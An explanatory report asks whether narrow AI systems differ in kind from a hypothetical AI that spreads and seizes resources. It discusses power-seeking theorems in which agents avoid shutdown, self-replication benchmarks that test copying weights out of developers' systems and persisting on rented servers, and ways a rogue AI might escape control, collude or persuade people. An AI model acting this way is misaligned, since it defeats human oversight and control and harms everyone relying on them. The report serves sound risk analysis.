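# Whether Narrow AI Systems Differ in Kind from a Colonising Intelligence

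## What is being compared, and what would make the difference categorical?

Narrow AI is software that does one task or a small family of related tasks. Video platforms use it to decide which clip a viewer sees next, and hospitals use it to mark suspicious spots on chest scans. This report uses "colonising intelligence" for the opposite extreme, an AI that spreads beyond its original setting and takes over resources as it goes. Nobody has built such an AI, which would move from computer networks into markets and factories and, in the extreme case, onto other planets.

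An AI system that finds tumours is clearly different from a colonising intelligence. The harder question is whether they differ in kind, so that even a perfect tumour-finder would be no closer to colonising anything, or only in degree. A further question is whether the difference shrinks as AI systems become more general.

Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, traces the popularity of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a book he co-edited in 2005; "narrow AI" became its antonym. Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, contrasted the two in terms of danger. Narrow AI plays chess or answers quiz questions, while a general AI with internet access could break into thousands of computers and copy itself onto them. The general AI in this contrast differs from the narrow one in two ways, which are best considered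 separately. It can do more tasks, and it acts on its own initiative.

### What a trained model is

Most modern AI, narrow or general, is a trained model, which is a very large mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Its developers collect examples (the training data), choose an objective (a formula that scores the outputs), and let a computer adjust the function's internal numbers until the score stops improving. They do not write the rule that connects input to output. In a neural network, the internal numbers are "weights", the strengths of the connections between layers of simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, gives the example of an image model whose first layers come to detect edges and simple shapes, and whose deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

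Software that looks for lung nodules, the small spots that may be early cancer, is among the examples of medical AI that most people would name, according to Siemens Healthineers, a maker of medical scanners. The software takes in a scan and outputs marked locations, each with a probability. It is trained on scans that radiologists have already marked, and the objective rewards agreement with them. This training does not prepare the model for other kinds of input. Innovation Origins, a technology magazine, reports that a bowel-cancer detector found cancer with 93% certainty in a photograph of a hospital ceiling, taken by accident. That is an anecdote, not a study, but the explanation is ordinary. The training images all showed bowels, some with cancer and some without, so the model had never had to deal with anything else.

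A feed ranker, the part of a video app that orders the clips, has the same structure but works on different data. It takes a user's viewing history and a batch of candidate videos and scores each video. The third example, Claude Code, is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. When a user asks it to find out why a program crashes, the language model inside it requests files, issues commands, reads the results and picks the next command until the job is done or it stops without finishing.

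| | Nodule detector | Feed ranker | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | a chest scan | viewing history and candidate videos | an instruction, files, results of earlier commands |
| Output | marked spots with probabilities | a score for each video | text, including commands that other software carries out |
| Typical objective | agreement with radiologists | correct prediction of clicks or viewing time | prediction of text, then human approval and success on checkable tasks |
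| Typical training data | scans with radiologists' marks | the platform's own logs | text and code from across the internet, plus feedback |

The same basic procedure produces all three, but they differ in the breadth of their data and in what their outputs are connected to.

### Narrow systems, general-purpose models and agents

A narrow system is one that developers build and train for a single task or a small family of tasks. The nodule detector, for example, fails when given an image of a ceiling. Goertzel's practical test for narrowness is whether a human usually has to reprogram or reconfigure the system after a small change in context or specification before it works as well again.

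A general-purpose model performs many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each one. The official definitions are looser. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda that grew out of a May 2026 meeting with more than 100 participants, includes any system that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does the same. By an everyday standard, AlphaFold 3 does one kind of thing, predicting molecular structures, but the report counts it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to predict protein interactions or find where small molecules bind.

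Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that the contrast between narrow AI and AGI tends to conflate a system's ability to learn tasks with its ability to perform them. A system that can do very little today might be able to learn almost anything with months of new training. "Generality" has to cover the breadth of tasks and environments in which a system performs well or can learn to. How to measure that breadth is a separate dispute.

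An agent is a system that chooses actions for their effects on its surroundings. This too is a working definition, since *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the literature and found no standard one. The paper compares two company definitions. OpenAI's concerns the result, a task that the system completes independently for the user, while Anthropic's concerns control over the steps, with the language model directing its own process and tool use. Neither mentions breadth, and an agent can be narrow.

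In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade four systems on autonomy, effect on the environment, complexity of goals, and generality. Waymo's driverless car gets higher grades than ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, on the first three and a lower grade on generality. The grades are judgements, not measurements, but the ordering is hard to dispute. This is awkward for anyone who treats narrow systems as safe to set aside. The Singapore agenda excludes self-driving cars because they are narrow, although the car moves two tonnes of metal through traffic and the chatbot only produces text.

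Developers can often turn a general-purpose model into an agent without changing the model itself. They add "scaffolding", software that supplies memory, a browser or a command line and feeds the results back to the model. The same weights can power a chatbot in one product and an agent in another.

### What "colonising" adds

A colonising intelligence is both able and disposed to spread into new domains and acquire resources there. The phrase is shorthand adopted for this question, not an established technical term. Most writing on AI risk uses the term "power-seeking" AI, where power means, roughly, anything that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, such as money, computers or staying switched on.

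The usual argument for expecting the disposition starts from that definition. If power helps with almost any goal, agents with very different goals will have the same motive to seek it, and designers will struggle to find a useful goal that doesn't create this motive. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) presents this as the core of the standard argument for catastrophe, and adds that there are many ways to resist the argument. For example, a person may want something badly and still have scruples they wouldn't abandon for any instrumental gain.

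An AI system can be able to take more than a task requires without being disposed to, and vice versa. The benchmark *SysAdmin* (2026) tests only for disposition, so a model that never takes more than it needs might still be able to. The test puts a model in the role of system administrator, fixes the minimum resources and permissions that a job requires, and measures how far the model exceeds that minimum when nobody has told it to take more.

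Some familiar things also spread without any such disposition. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination spreads without trying to, and that even computer viruses, a closer analogy, lack the relevant agency and intelligence. A virus also stays within the kind of machine its author wrote it for. A large platform's feed ranker is easier to mistake for a system that extends its own reach, because it may serve a billion phones, but the company's engineers put it there.

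Colonising also doesn't have to involve war. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that an AI bent on long-run expansion might do best to cooperate with people on Earth while it builds an independent base elsewhere. This is speculation, but it is a reason to leave hostility out of the definition of colonising. The abilities an AI would need to spread are a separate question from the definition.

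### Three meanings of "categorical"

Someone who calls the difference categorical may mean that no system falls between the two kinds. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) sorts AI into domain-specific systems and a hypothetical universal type with abstract thinking, motivation, consciousness and emotions. It correctly notes that a chess program cannot generate images. But the scheme has no place for Claude Code, which can both write a chess program and run a statistical regression, and which nobody has shown to be conscious.

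Most of the literature recognises intermediate cases between narrow and general systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as a matter of degree. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) classes even foundation models (models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses) as mostly narrow, because people still have to tune them, though it grants that narrowness comes in degrees. Goertzel draws a comparison with biology, where researchers study viruses despite having no crisp definition of life.

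The one attempt at a hard formal line is *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which defines narrow AI as a system whose logic is too weak to express whole-number arithmetic. For logics that weak, a procedure exists that settles every question, so someone could in principle certify the system's behaviour. General intelligence, on this account, needs arithmetic and therefore inherits its undecidable questions. The mathematical contrast is real, but it doesn't separate narrow AI from general intelligence, because any ordinary programming language can express whole-number arithmetic without being intelligent, and even a spreadsheet's code would count as general.

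A different claim is that improving whatever makes a narrow system good at its task would never produce a colonising intelligence, because that requires a different mechanism. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum as the first of four fallacies in AI forecasting. She borrows an analogy from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened early claims of progress in AI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The analogy shows how this meaning of a categorical difference differs from the previous one. Kites, balloons and aeroplanes reach heights between a treetop and the moon, but the gap is still categorical because better climbing cannot cross it.

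Goertzel holds a version of this view for AI. His "core AGI hypothesis" is that building broad intelligence that generalises strongly is qualitatively different from building narrow intelligence. He reports that researchers are far from consensus on it, and that many who came to AGI through the success of neural networks expect step-by-step improvement to be enough. Mitchell was writing in mid-2021 and Goertzel in 2023, so their lists of what AI could not do are dated, though the point about mechanism has held up better. Language models became broad after training on an enormous range of text, but that is no evidence that a nodule detector would become broad after training on more nodules.

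*AGI as Second Being* (2025) takes the claim further, arguing that no amount of breadth amounts to generality unless something deeper supports it, since answers in many domains may only recombine old data. That could be right about understanding and still be irrelevant here, because whether a system has spread across the world's data centres doesn't depend on whether it did so by recombining old data.

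The remaining possibility is a threshold, where a smooth change in the causes produces an abrupt change in the outcome. Suppose 100 children in a school have flu and each passes the virus to 0.9 others on average. The tenth round of infection produces about 35 new cases, and the outbreak is dying out. If each child infects 1.1 others instead, the tenth round produces about 259, and the number keeps climbing until the virus runs short of children to infect. The virus and the mechanism are the same, and every value between 0.9 and 1.1 is possible, so the two outbreaks are not categorically different in either of the earlier senses, even though their outcomes are very different.

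Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect something milder but similar in AI, with "phase shifts" in what a system can do when developers add tools, reasoning or memory to an otherwise unchanged model. Their paper provides a framework but does not test whether any such shift is sharp enough to count as a threshold for spreading, which is an empirical question.

If narrow systems and a colonising intelligence work by different mechanisms, a hospital can improve its detector indefinitely without bringing it any closer to a colonising intelligence. But if only a threshold separates them, a long record of harmless systems below that threshold is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

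### Three ways the gap might close

The obvious route is for the narrow system itself to become general. Developers could extend a nodule detector to the whole chest and then to other organs and kinds of scan, or training on one task could produce abilities nobody trained for. The mechanism claim, if correct, would block only this route.

A general system might instead take over the narrow task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions, as a routine example of fine-tuning, a general-purpose model that developers train further on a large collection of radiological images. If a hospital replaced its old detector with such a model, the detector would not have changed, but a system with far wider abilities would now read the scans. The two systems may differ in kind as much as before, but reading scans would no longer be a task for narrow AI alone.

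A narrow system can also become part of an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a medical AI that suggests a diagnosis for a doctor to review with one that administers treatment through connected devices. The diagnostic component could be identical in both. Carlsmith likewise leaves room for an agent that consists entirely of interacting parts, none of which plans anything. The detector's weights stay fixed and its accuracy need not improve, because the change is in how it is connected to other components. Studying the detector alone would therefore not reveal the change.

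## What would an AI need in order to spread and take over resources?

The best case for a categorical gap starts from what spreading requires. An AI that spreads needs a wide action space, meaning that its outputs can have many different effects. It also needs a broad world model, an internal representation that it can use to predict the results of an action, and that covers banks and server logs as well as lungs. It must plan over weeks or months, and know what it is, where it runs and who can switch it off. It must have goals that extend beyond its current task. It must also be able to copy itself and pay for the computers that the copies run on.

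| Requirement | Nodule detector | Feed ranker | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide action space | marks on a scan | the order of clips | any command its user's permissions allow |
| Broad world model | lungs, as scanners show them | viewing habits | much of what people have written down |
| Long-range planning | none | none, if it only predicts the next click | tasks of many steps |
| Awareness of its situation | none | none | partial: it can describe itself and inspect the computer it works on |
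| Goals past the task | none | disputed | disputed |
| Means to copy itself and pay | none | none; engineers install it | some of the component skills |

Closer agreement with radiologists would not help the detector meet any of the requirements in the table. The gap between the detector and a colonising intelligence is categorical in the mechanism sense. Claude Code, however, has at least some of what most rows require, and developers are working to add more. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note that much research goes into longer planning and greater agency, because systems with these abilities can do more of the work that people do now. They also warn against treating internet access as a narrow action space, because the head of an organisation could today do the whole job remotely.

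### Three conditions, and what narrow systems don't know

Carlsmith reduces the requirements to three. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring significant power when done very well. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which sets out his argument, gives scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy as examples. Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that those models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

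Existing systems often meet one condition without the others. A program that predicts protein structures outperforms every biologist at one part of scientific research, but it does not plan. A chess engine plans, but only within a chess game. Waymo's car plans in real traffic but has no representation of who owns the company. General-purpose models have the best claim to advanced capability across several fields. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* reports that OpenAI says its models solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in 88 hours, and that Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code its engineers merge.

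Bengio and colleagues argue that narrow systems, such as those that already outperform people at detecting cancer in medical images, are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. They argue that even a superhuman narrow system could not escape by itself if developers choose its field carefully and leave out skills such as persuasion and hacking. They allow two exceptions, both for narrow systems that are also agents and try to preserve themselves. Such an agent might collude with others whose skills complement its own, or find a way to build a more capable version of itself.

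The argument is sound for nodule detectors, but whether it holds for other narrow systems depends on their field. A model trained only to find security flaws in software would be as specialised as the detector, yet it would have one of the skills that Bengio and colleagues want to leave out.

### Do most goals favour keeping options open?

We can fill in some rows of the table by inspecting a system's outputs and permissions, but this doesn't show whether the system has goals beyond its task. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) approached that question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* with a theorem that doesn't assume the agent has any human traits.

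The setting is a Markov decision process, with a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to the next, and a reward attached to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy yields the most total reward over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next state counts. As γ approaches 1, later rewards count almost as much as earlier ones, so the states the agent ends up in matter most.

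Suppose a patient agent must choose between two branches. The left branch leads only to shutdown. The right branch leads to three other end states, and the agent can pick any of them and stay there. If the rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one lies on the right 3 times in 4. In those cases, the agent avoids shutdown without placing any special value on survival.

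The result doesn't depend on random draws. Take any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 1, and shuffle them over the end states. Of the 24 arrangements, 6 put the 10 on the left and 18 put it on the right. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another, and the agent can reach those futures only by taking one of the two actions. Then at least as many shufflings favour the action with more options as favour the other. They define the power of a state s as

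POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect from s, R(s) is the reward of s itself, which the agent can no longer influence, and E averages over possible reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3.

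The paper uses the video game Pac-Man as one illustration. If the rules stay the same but the scoring is replaced with an arbitrary one, for most scorings it is still better not to let the ghosts catch the player, because more can happen in a game that continues. The paper only conjectures that patient agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

None of this applies to a nodule detector, because its next input is the next patient's scan regardless of what it marked on the last one. In the theorem's terms, all its outputs are equivalent actions, since they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. No output keeps more options open than another, so outputs differ only in how well they score on the current scan. In a real hospital, a marked spot may bring the patient back for a second scan, but training on a fixed set of labelled scans doesn't reward the detector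 for that.

A feed ranker affects its later inputs, since what it shows changes what the user watches next. But if engineers train it only to predict the next click, it resembles an agent with γ = 0. With rewards drawn as in the example, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either branch, regardless of how many end states each leads to.

Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, a classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no goal, but one that artificially counts one class double has a preference. A hospital might want missed cancers to count double. Its detector would then have a preference of sorts, but could act on it only when classifying the scan it was given.

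### What survives the objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes what follows from it. He argues that the theorem concerns shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs agents that pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent that wants to be well placed to reach its goals may want to save the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds in his own formal work that superintelligent agents may favour keeping options open. Gallow points out that disempowering people could close options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. He also argues that very few goals are useful to agents in general without further assumptions about what the agents want.

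Thorstad's next objection is a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander through but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which gives designers an easy fix. But if a clever agent would regard all of Dreamland as much the same as being switched off, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

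His most damaging point is that counting shuffled values doesn't show how likely an outcome is. Someone meets an old lady at a crossing and values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If those values are shuffled, 18 of the 24 arrangements favour a crime, the same 3 in 4 as at the fork, but nobody concludes that a passer-by is 75% likely to commit one. People get their values from their upbringing and AIs get theirs from training, and neither process shuffles them. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. This addresses the objection that no real system is optimal, but it doesn't establish which goals training will produce.

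The remaining claim is that if an agent plans far ahead in a world its actions change, and training has given it goals its designers did not intend, more options will usually serve those goals. How often training produces such goals is an empirical question, and Thorstad offers little evidence for his reassurance on it. He told GPT-4o, an older chatbot, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused to give everyone tumours. A model's account of what it would do is weak evidence of how it acts, and some AI agents overstepped their instructions in 2026.

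The contrast between detector and agent still holds despite the objections, because it depends on whether a system's outputs affect its later inputs, not on how many goals the system has.

### Copying itself

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another as complex as itself, given that machine tools make things simpler than themselves. His solution combined a general-purpose builder, a stored description of the whole machine, and a copier. The builder follows the description to make a new machine, and the copier gives that machine a duplicate of the description. Von Neumann concluded that machines above a certain threshold of complexity can reproduce and even produce more complex machines, while those below it can make only simpler ones.

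Copying software is trivial. A model's weights are a file, and the same command can copy a nodule detector or a language model. The hard parts are getting access to the file, finding and paying for a computer to run it on, and keeping the copy running. Claude Code, for example, doesn't ordinarily have access to its own weights, which are stored on company servers rather than the user's laptop.

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released RepliBench, a benchmark that divides the abilities an AI would need to spread into 20 families of tasks. These cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new machines and persisting there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the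 20 families, and on 9 when only the hardest versions were counted. Models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that two leading models scored above 60% on its self-replication tests, but judged that an attempt in real-world conditions was unlikely to succeed.

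These scores can overstate or understate what an AI could do in a real escape. An AI with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four only 13% of the time if the stages are independent, and a real escape may not allow ten attempts. But the tested models are older than the strongest ones of 2026, which may do better. The tests also measure only ability, since the testers told the models what to do.

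### Is intelligence enough?

Even an AI that met all the requirements so far might lack things that thinking cannot supply, argues Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, in The Korea Times. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Mukunda adds that intelligence achieves most where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding and mathematics, whereas cancer research depends on experiments in living bodies, which take years to respond. Progress also gets harder over time. Since the early 1970s, for example, the research workforce needed to double the density of computer chips has grown more than eighteenfold.

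*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a magazine essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, argues that AI systems could not maintain themselves without the people who mine the metals, run the power stations, build the chip factories and lay the cables. A superintelligence would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity. Replacing those people would require a fully automated economy, and every large step towards one would give humans a chance to intervene. The essay adds that robotics advances far more slowly than software.

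The bottlenecks are real, and they would prevent an AI from expanding from a data centre to the asteroids in a few days through intelligence alone. They are weaker evidence that it would never get there. Bengio and colleagues agree that a rogue AI would depend on human industry until robots are good enough, but they add that it could pay people, persuade leaders or steal money. Similarly, the Manhattan Project's physicists relied on uranium plants they didn't own, and some of them had helped persuade a government that a bomb was worth pursuing.

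Humans may cooperate with an AI even if it doesn't deceive them. Mukunda cites the roughly $760 billion that four technology companies expect to invest this year as a sign of how much material AI needs. That spending also means people are already building much of the material base, for commercial reasons. Dependence on humans might keep an AI friendly but still let it grow. How tight the bottlenecks are also depends on where the AI is spreading. It needs access and money to move into existing data centres, but it would need an entire industry to build new ones on another planet.

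### What the silent sky can tell us

If intelligent machines tend to colonise, some older civilisation's machines might have reached us by now. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates that a ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light needs 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth's orbit could gather within hours. At that speed, the probe would cross the Galaxy in about ten million years, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. The Fermi paradox is the tension between this apparent ease of spreading and the fact that astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. The "Great Filter" is a name for whatever stops lifeless matter from developing into civilisations that spread between the stars.

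In his short post *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a civilisation with AI could easily colonise the universe, so the Great Filter must strike before AI becomes possible. Either AI is hard to build, or humans are close to building it and the filter must lie behind us. The first option seems less plausible now that AI systems write most of one leading developer's code, though none of these systems has shown that it could colonise anything.

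Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, argues mainly that advanced species die out because they have too few children. Their machines could carry on without them, yet we see none colonising the Galaxy. He infers that machines never become conscious and remain tools, which stop working once their makers are gone. If that were right, the lack of visible colonising machines would be evidence that narrow AI differs in kind from a colonising intelligence.

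Dougan's inference from silence depends on how many civilisations have built advanced AI. Let N be the number within reach that did so long enough ago, and p the chance that each gives rise to a coloniser we would have noticed. If the cases are independent, the probability of silence is (1 − p)^N. With N = 100 and p = 0.05, it is about 0.6%, so silence would be strong evidence that p is lower. With N = 0, it is 100% whatever p is, so silence is no evidence about machines. Dougan would need a reason to believe that N is large, and he gives none. He also assumes that colonising requires consciousness, although a system might plan, copy itself and acquire resources without it.

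Many explanations make N small. Life may rarely begin, or rarely become intelligent. Ivliev's survey includes an argument by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord that taking full account of uncertainty about the biology makes it quite plausible that we are alone. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that superintelligence destroys its makers before they settle other planets, so technical civilisations last only 100 to 200 years. On optimistic assumptions about life, that leaves one or two in the Galaxy at any time. But a superintelligence that had killed its makers would still exist, and Garrett calls machine civilisations especially well adapted to space. His proposal explains the absence of machines only if they perish too, as they might in a nuclear war.

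Other explanations make p small. Probes may not survive the journey, or settlements may fail to found new ones, which would leave large regions empty. Colonisers may also be hard to see. One commenter on Armstrong's post estimates that we could not detect Earth's own stray radio signals from a light year away, and that searches have ruled out little beyond gigantic engineering works. Ivliev expects expansion to be quiet but still counts the lack of alien probes nearby as evidence. This evidence is weak, because nobody has searched the Solar System for ten-kilogram objects.

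Another commenter suggests that most AIs have goals limited to their own planet, because designers who care about safety and weapons makers who want efficiency would both restrict them in this way. The commenter argues that energy from other stars, which might seem useful for almost any goal, would arrive too late to help with a local one. Such an AI could take over its own planet without leaving any trace visible from Earth.

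## Is generality a matter of degree, or is there a threshold?

Much of what an AI would need to spread is generality. If generality is a matter of degree, a nodule detector and a colonising intelligence are far apart on the same scale, and the useful question is how fast AI systems are moving along it. If there is a threshold, which side a system is on matters more than how fast AI systems are moving.

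The word "general" has meant several things from the start. The jasmi.news essay *agi (disambiguation)*, on the history of the term AGI, quotes an early definition by Goertzel that requires some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control" as well as the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. Researchers who try to measure generality mostly leave out self-understanding and self-control and look only at tasks.

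### A single score for every agent

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its performance across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over all μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. E is the set of all computable environments, and μ is one of them, such as a maze or a game of noughts and crosses. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

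Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 1 in the third environment and 0 in the others gets 0.125. A generalist that scores 0.5 in all three gets 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.4375, so it scores higher overall despite being mediocre at everything. But a different specialist, which scores 0.875 in the first environment and 0 in the others, also gets 0.4375. We therefore can't distinguish a narrow system from a general one by the total alone, because it doesn't reflect how an agent's ability is distributed.

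The total also depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language can be long in another. If a change of language swapped the weights of the first and third environments, the specialist in the third would get 0.5 and overtake the generalist. Hutter and Jan Leike showed in a 2015 paper how much the choice of language can matter. The score also can't be calculated exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. AIXI, Hutter's design for an agent with the highest possible score, has the same problem, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat it as a theoretical benchmark rather than something to build.

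The formula gives a clear meaning to the claim that generality is a matter of degree. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, places machine intelligence on a continuum that ends in this ideal agent, with human-level AI at a point along the way. A nodule detector would be very near the bottom. The shortest program that simulates patients' chests and the scanners used on them must be extremely long, so that environment has a tiny weight, and a perfect detector would score hardly more than a bad one.

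### Having skills and learning them

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough data or build it in by hand. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the tasks differ from that experience. If two programs play a new board game equally well, one after 50 practice games and the other after 50 million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure. Fast learners also score higher on Legg and Hutter's formula, but only because slow learners miss reward while they learn.

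A nodule detector with fixed weights has no intelligence in Chollet's sense, because it learns nothing from the scans it reads. The procedure that trained it is fairly general, though, since much the same one also produces feed rankers and language models. People who disagree about how far narrow AI is from general AI are sometimes measuring different things, with some looking at the trained system and others at the training procedure.

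In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rank computing methods on a "ladder of generality", where each rung reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task. Engineers had to rebuild or rewire early machines. Stored programs let them write code instead, machine learning let them supply examples in place of code, and with a language model a sentence of instructions is often enough. The ladder has no obvious break between narrow and general. But Narayanan and Kapoor caution that effort has fallen much less in fields where mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is hard, as with self-driving cars.

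Other schemes grade finished systems. *Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, divides systems into narrow and general, then rates the systems in each group by performance. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is "virtuoso" narrow AI, meaning it performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Early chatbots are "emerging" general AI, roughly as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of tasks.

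Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't use this two-way split. They grade breadth itself, with five levels above zero:

| Level | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| 2 | a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's driverless car |
| 3 | several fields that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| 4 | most fields of human thinking | none given |
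| 5 | all of them | none given |

The two chatbots have the same generality level, although Claude could operate a browser and ChatGPT-3.5 could only write. Tools raised Claude's grades for autonomy and effect on the environment but not its grade for generality, so a system can become much better at acting on the world without becoming more general. The grades also only rank systems, so they don't show whether moving from level 3 to level 4 needs a little more training or an invention nobody has made.

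### Is human intelligence itself specialised?

All these scales treat human beings as an example of general intelligence, or at least as a reference point for it. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, denied that human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument on a podcast that people think of themselves as general only because they don't notice the tasks they can't do. His example is chess, where good play depends on searching through huge numbers of possible moves. Human memory is too small for that, so even the best players lose to cheap software.

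Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns from. But he argued that a brain with enough time, memory and data can in theory learn anything a computer can compute, and he thinks AI foundation models can too. He gave more weight to the fact that humans, who evolved to hunt and gather, invented chess and 747s than to how badly they play chess.

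In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They grant for the sake of argument that brains are approximately universal computers, but argue that people still handle only a small fraction of all possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite.

Each side is right by its own standard, but neither standard is much use for comparing a nodule detector with a person. Hassabis's test is too easy, because a home computer from 1985 could also learn anything computable with the right program and unlimited time and memory, while no physical system could pass LeCun's. The important limit is what a system can learn from a realistic amount of experience.

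#### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version in 1997, for programs that search for the best solution to a problem. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning.

Suppose, for example, that each of three scans either shows a nodule or doesn't, so there are eight possible sets of answers. A learner sees the answers for the first two scans and has to guess the third. The eight sets form four pairs that differ only in the third answer, and whatever the learner guesses, it is right for one set in each pair and wrong for the other. Every learner is therefore right for exactly four of the eight sets, and a sensible rule does no better than its opposite.

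The theorem does show that a learner can't beat others without assumptions that suit its problems. But its average counts every possible set of answers equally, and once there are more than a handful of scans, almost all of those sets have no pattern. If we could learn nothing about one patient's lungs from another's, neither detectors nor radiologists could learn to read scans. Real tasks share a lot of structure, such as solid objects, causes that come before effects, and language, so one set of assumptions can suit many tasks. The theorem also doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives more weight to simple environments.

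Goldfeder and colleagues' second version of the argument is about resources. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost nothing for each, so it loses to a specialist. This holds only if the system divides its energy equally and learns nothing on one task that helps with another. It could instead spend half its energy on the most important task, a quarter on the next and so on, which leaves plenty for the first few. It could also use specialist systems. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology) that a future general agent could play superhuman chess by downloading and running a chess engine, even if its language model were mediocre at the game.

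If LeCun is right that humans are specialists, then a specialised intelligence has already spread over nearly all the land on Earth and sent people to the Moon, so being specialised in his sense doesn't prevent an intelligence from colonising. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend replacing AGI as a target with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at anything important they do and at useful things they can't do. That would include running companies and breaking into computers. According to The Decoder, LeCun isn't worried because he thinks intelligence doesn't bring with it a wish to dominate, which is a claim about disposition and doesn't depend on how broad a system is.

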